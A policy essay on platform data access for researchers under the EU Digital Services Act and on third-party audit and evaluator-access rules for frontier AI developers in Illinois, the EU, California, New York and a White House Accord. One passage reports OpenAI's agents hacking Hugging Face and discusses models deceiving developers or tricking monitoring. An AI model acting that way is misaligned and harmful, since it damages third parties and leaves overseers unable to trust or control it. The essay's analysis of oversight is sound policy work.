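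In January 2026, Jordan's House committee published the Commission's decision on X, which it had obtained by subpoena, and presented it as proof of secret European censorship. But the Commission is required to publish such decisions, and it released the 181-page text in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). The committee's release let researchers see the evidence against X, including the 4.7% acceptance rate, about four months earlier.

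There is some evidence that the pressure delayed the fine. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had put off finishing the X case during trade talks with Washington. But these cases are slow even when the American government has no stake in them. The X case took about two years, and the case against the Chinese marketplace AliExpress took longer. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in mid-2026 over illegal and counterfeit products.

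Enforcement continued after the fine. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* lists new preliminary findings in 2026 against Meta over addictive design and against TikTok over children's accounts. In December, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described enforcement as in full swing.

Progress on researcher access was slower. On October 24, 2025, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A preliminary finding lets a company see the evidence and respond before any fine. Meta told The Hill that it disagreed and that its changes to its data tools met the law's requirements. Seven months after the announcement, X was still the only company the Commission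 had fined over researcher access. Child safety has become a more popular cause in Europe, so competition for the Commission's attention may explain the delay just as well as fear of American retaliation does.

The companies have had little success against the law in court. Amazon and Zalando lost challenges to their classification as very large platforms and have appealed. In October 2026 the EU's General Court also rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat. X has complained that strict evidence rules made it harder to defend itself. In *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) expected judges to examine that complaint. If the Commission lost on this point, a fine could be undone without weakening researchers' right to data.

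### Yearly audits that the platforms pay for

Article 37 requires every very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense. The platform chooses the firm, usually a large accounting or consulting company. The auditor can't have sold the platform consulting services on the audited subjects in the previous 12 months, can't make its fee depend on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years. The platform must give the auditor access to its records and premises. If the auditor finds a violation and recommends a fix, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about the violation or why it won't follow the recommendation.

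The auditors do find violations. In 2024, the first year, they audited 19 services, and only Wikipedia's report contained no negative conclusion, according to Compact, a Dutch technology journal. But auditors judge a platform on dozens of separate duties, and a single small failure makes the overall result negative, so these results alone don't show that they are much tougher than Gujarat's auditors were under the old system. Bekavac and Palmieri consider only one of the first year's reports truly critical, the one on X, which then switched auditors.

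Some companies keep a critical auditor. In 2026 FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age checks across its site, saying they would threaten privacy and send users to less safe sites, an argument FTI rejected. FTI's audits have clearly documented its objection but haven't changed Pornhub's policy, and only the Commission or a court can force that change.

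The bigger weakness is what the auditors measure. The law leaves terms such as "timely" and "diligently" undefined, and its audit rules require the company to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor can therefore end up checking whether the company met its own standards. Bekavac and Palmieri say auditors have mostly checked procedures.

Researcher access is a good example, because the law doesn't define "publicly accessible" data either. An auditor who accepted Meta's old limit of 25,000 followers could have confirmed that every qualifying post was in the Content Library without noticing that half the posts in a user's feed were missing. X's audit in 2027 could have the same problem if it only counts how many days X takes to answer an application. Also comparing the API with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did for Instagram and TikTok, would cost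 more but could reveal missing data.

Auditors also review the yearly reports in which platforms assess their own risks. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied the first three rounds, found five major gaps, and concluded that the reports were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form. A stricter audit of a vague report would help only a little, because the company has already chosen which risks to describe.

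### How much of the retreat the law would have prevented

Under the Commission's reading of the law, Twitter's 2023 price increase would have been illegal, at least as applied to researchers who study risks in the EU. The law would also have helped the New York University team, because it requires platforms to publish the main criteria advertisers use to target ads, which the team had needed its browser extension to collect. Americans who study only American politics would have gained less, since research has to shed light on a risk in Europe to qualify for data access.

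The law did not stop Meta from closing CrowdTangle in August 2024, a year after the duty to share public data began. The Commission had opened a case in April that covered the planned closure, and Meta responded by adding public dashboards for the European elections in June. The law requires companies to give access to data, but it doesn't require them to keep a particular tool or make its replacement as easy to use.

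Pressure from the Commission may have improved that replacement. Meta lowered its follower limit to 100 on November 10, 2025, 17 days after the preliminary finding against it. Its engineers had probably started on the change before the finding, and Meta had already cut the limit once. But researchers had complained about the old limit for years, and a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue gave Meta a much stronger reason to listen.

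The law has done least to prevent delays. An election campaign lasts a few weeks, but X was fined for its refusal only after two years. Neither the fine nor a later court victory can recover posts that users or platforms deleted in the meantime. Faster temporary orders would help more than larger fines, if courts kept them in force until researchers had collected the data.

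## Audit and access duties for AI companies

The EU requires the largest online platforms to hire an auditor and to share data with independent researchers. AI companies face much lighter duties. As of December 2026, no American law in effect requires the developers of the most advanced models to undergo a safety audit. Illinois will require one from 2028, and the EU's AI rules call for outside evaluators in some cases. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December.

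### The Illinois audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's yearly audit requirement as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York.

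The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. As training methods improve, companies can build equally capable models with less computing power, which could put them below the first threshold. A company with nothing to sell, as Safe Superintelligence has been, could also avoid the audit, however powerful its model.

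The company chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, so a big accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. No state official approves the choice, and the company can keep the same auditor indefinitely.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". A shareholding surely counts, so Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire as an auditor if it still owns part of Goodfire. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic and the free credits that METR uses are harder cases.

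The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on its premises and forbidding notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews. An auditor could argue that it can't assess the company's internal controls, as the Act requires, without talking to staff, but the company would have some room to resist.

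The audit report covers whether the company substantially complied, any significant failures and their causes, the company's internal controls, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

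If the attorney general asks for the report, the Act also guarantees access only "with redactions", so state officials might need a subpoena to see the rest. The auditor has no right to publish its own version or to say that a redaction was unjustified. METR has both rights under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate audit to cost about $1 million, so a company that skipped its first audit might lose little more than it saved. The attorney general could perhaps count several violations, since the company would also have failed to publish a report.

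An unfavorable audit doesn't trigger an automatic penalty, but it could still lead to one. The Act separately penalizes a company that breaks its own safety framework, the document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risks. An auditor who found such a violation would be giving the attorney general evidence. This makes the audit matter more, but it also gives the company another reason to prefer a lenient auditor and to redact heavily.

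The company writes that framework itself, so an auditor could find that the company had followed all its rules without judging whether the rules were any good, as with Europe's platform audits. The Act requires companies to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first published report may take a while.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The company must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act itself doesn't require an outsider to do any of the testing.

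The terms on outsiders are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission and that was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

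Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, several times as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

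- the most capable version on the market
- the version with the fewest safety restrictions
- the model's chains of thought, where they exist

The company picks these evaluators, but it has to publish the criteria it uses. It can't train its models on their questions without permission.

The Code also gives evaluators much of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically, such as by suing evaluators or closing their accounts, for testing or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would make the danger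 much worse.

These are the best terms for evaluators in any of the rules discussed here, but they apply only to people the company has accepted and to systemic risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They wouldn't have helped Reid Southen, whose work on Midjourney was about copyright.

The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

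### Reporting and whistleblowing in the state laws

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. In 2025, a State Assembly committee added yearly third-party audits to SB 53 but delayed them until 2030 so that the "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow. The final law left them out. It requires a company only to report how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, so a company can comply by reporting that they were not involved.

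New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature revise it, and the revisions brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table compares the three laws, based on the Illinois text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and summaries of the California law from BillTrack50 and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

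| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as New York |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No section of its own | Protects safety staff |
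| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three make companies publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California's reports go to the public, whereas the comparable EU disclosures go to regulators. Anyone can therefore check a California report for contradictions, but not against the evidence behind it.

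New York and Illinois define a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt, catastrophic harm only if it has happened, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was probably far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's duty to report the hack would depend mostly on whether the agents had tricked its monitoring in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

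The whistleblower rules would do little for evaluators. Illinois protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. Large companies must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. The law doesn't protect employees who report to an outside auditor, or auditors themselves, since they aren't employees. California's law has a similar list of protected recipients. It was in effect when OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute over contacts with METR, but it does not protect conversations with METR.

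A general New York labor law protects workers, including some individual contractors, who report a substantial danger to the public. It could help a self-employed tester hired by a company, but it would probably not help METR as an organization.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies promised controls on their models, staff with enough authority to apply them, outside evaluation, and review by an independent board committee. Basu (2026) summed up part of these terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

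Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold the first board review by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

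The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards are due. The reported terms also don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to meet the December deadline by naming evaluators who already work there, while Nvidia and SpaceX may have more to do.

In 2023, seven companies, including four of the Accord's six signers, made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden, but these produced little that outsiders could enforce. O'Brien and Miller wrote at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't say who would do the auditing. Biden also ordered companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

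Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord, was FTC chairman when the agency investigated Media Matters. He may not treat AI auditors the same way, since the administration asked for these audits. But the Accord offers little protection to auditors who embarrass the administration.

The Accord could gain legal force indirectly. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so if a company's framework included its promise to hire an auditor, the company would have to keep that promise or formally change it. A company could add the promise at almost no cost to show it was serious.

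### Six questions from platform research

The six questions below help judge how well each of these rules would have withstood what platform researchers went through. They are based on the closed tools, high prices, company-controlled data, suspended accounts and canceled grants that researchers faced, and on X's replacement of a critical auditor.

In the table, "no" is the best answer for an outside evaluator and earns one point, while "partly" earns half a point. The scores are based on the rules as written, since nobody has yet tested most of them in a dispute.

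| Question | Illinois audit | EU Act and Code | California and New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company refuse? | No, though the first fine is small | Partly: it can decline to sign the Code | Yes: they require no audit | Yes |
| Can it choose the auditor? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it control the money? | Partly: it pays, but not by result | Partly: some access is free, but evaluators may need other funding | Yes | Yes |
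| Can it block publication? | Partly: it can redact | No, but it can delay | Yes | Yes |
| Can it retaliate? | Partly: the law protects only staff | No, if it has accepted the evaluator | Partly: the law protects only staff | Yes |
| Can a new government undo it? | Partly: it takes a legislature or a court | Partly: changing the Act takes a majority of EU lawmakers | Partly: it takes a legislature or a court | Yes, at once |
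| **Score out of 6** | **3** | **3.5** | **1** | **0** |

In every column of the table, the company chooses its own auditor. Judging by the Gujarat experiment, this is probably the most harmful gap, though the shortage of auditors also makes it the hardest to close.

The Accord scores zero, but it has some value because it is the only one of these arrangements that should put auditors inside six companies within weeks, where they may find real problems. However, it does nothing to protect their access after the first report that damages a company.

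### Researchers nobody hired

Suppose that in 2029 an auditor in Illinois finds that a company followed its safety framework. A university biologist suspects that the company's model gives dangerous help with a virus the framework doesn't cover. The biologist can read the redacted audit and use the public chatbot like any other customer. She can't demand the company's test results, an older version of the model or a version without safety filters. If the company closes her account, the Illinois law gives her no right to get it back.

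Under the EU's Code, an independent researcher could apply for free access, but the company would decide whether to accept her. Her position would be similar to that of a researcher who applied to Twitter's academic program in 2021, though she would have better protection once accepted.

An auditor has to answer the question in the contract, usually whether the company complied, while an independent researcher can ask a question that neither the company nor the legislature thought of. A duty to hire an auditor doesn't protect uncommissioned work like Edelson and McCoy's on ad targeting or Giglietto's check of Facebook's data.

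The EU's Digital Services Act might give researchers some access to AI companies' data. A company has to share data with researchers if the European Commission classifies its chatbot as a very large search engine. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for that classification. But lawmakers wrote the act with posts, ads and feeds in mind, and it gives nobody the right to test an unreleased model.

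An access right for AI would have to cover different things from one for platforms. For studies of released models, it could require companies to keep old versions available for a year or two, publish basic statistics on how people use them, and restore accounts closed during good-faith research. None of these would expose a model's weights. A regulator would need to approve access to models without safety filters, much as European regulators now vet requests for platforms' internal data. That vetting was slow in its first year, which is a reason to start with the simpler rights.

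### Whether to require audits now

The main argument against an early mandate is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Illinois requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for AI. Auditors might respond by checking what is easy, such as whether the company held its meetings and signed its forms. California's committee thought the profession needed until 2030, two years longer than Illinois is giving it.

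Financial auditing had a similar start. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public, although American accountants had no formal auditing standards. They adopted the first ones in 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million in assets. Its auditors had never inspected the inventory. Audits can therefore be required before standards exist, but good standards may come only after a scandal.

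Each outsider who can see a model's weights or a company's research methods is also another target for thieves, and even careful evaluators make mistakes, as the theft of METR's API key showed. Illinois lets companies restrict auditors' notes and copies, which lowers the risk but makes it harder for auditors to check their work or defend it later. A law could instead require secure storage under the auditor's control, though this would cost more.

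Companies can also capture the mandates meant to restrain them. AI developers could hire friendly generalist auditors that depend on them for other business. The accounting firm EY, which sells audit and consulting services, had a guide for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), online by early November. Firms like EY know far more than METR about sampling records and testing internal controls, but they have less experience judging whether a model might deceive its developer.

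The worst outcome would be for a required audit to replace a better voluntary one. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond what Illinois will require. In 2028, Anthropic could end that arrangement, hire an accounting firm to review its paperwork, and still comply with the law. Customers might not notice the difference, since both reports would be labeled "independent".

Timing is a stronger reason to act now than the quality of the first audits. Europe passed its platform law in 2022, and researchers were still waiting for internal data four years later. If AI rules take as long, a legislature that waits for mature standards could act only after companies have withdrawn their voluntary access. It is also easier to pass a law while the companies are praising auditors than after an auditor has stopped one of them from launching a product. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House would be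 hard to repeat then.

Delaying the audit until 2028 was a reasonable compromise, but Illinois should use the time to fix the audit provisions. The legislature could give the attorney general the unredacted report, let auditors interview staff and comment on redactions, and protect employees who talk to auditors. These changes don't require an agreed method for measuring catastrophic risk. Random assignment of auditors can wait until there are enough auditors.

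### How the state laws could fall

President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law, and a judge would have to agree before any of them lost force.

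Congress could override the state laws directly. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists preemption of state AI laws among the administration's proposals. Supporters argue that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules for one model. That argument is weaker for frontier safety laws than for other AI laws, because California, New York and Illinois use much the same definitions and thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A company that complied with Illinois's law would have little extra to do in the other two states.

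A federal law could also be better than the state ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Illinois has said it would accept federal rules in place of its own if they required equivalent audits. The Accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary. But if Congress preempted the state laws without requiring audits, Illinois could not insist on this condition.

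In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Duball described Congress as still at an impasse in September 2026, with Trump opposed to federal AI safety legislation.

The courts may be the more immediate threat. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. The judges held that the law probably violated the First Amendment by forcing X to speak on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against a requirement to publish an audit. The argument would be weaker, because an auditor's account of whether a company tested its model is closer to the factual disclosures courts usually accept. A report on political manipulation by chatbots would be easier to challenge than one on the theft of model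 weights.
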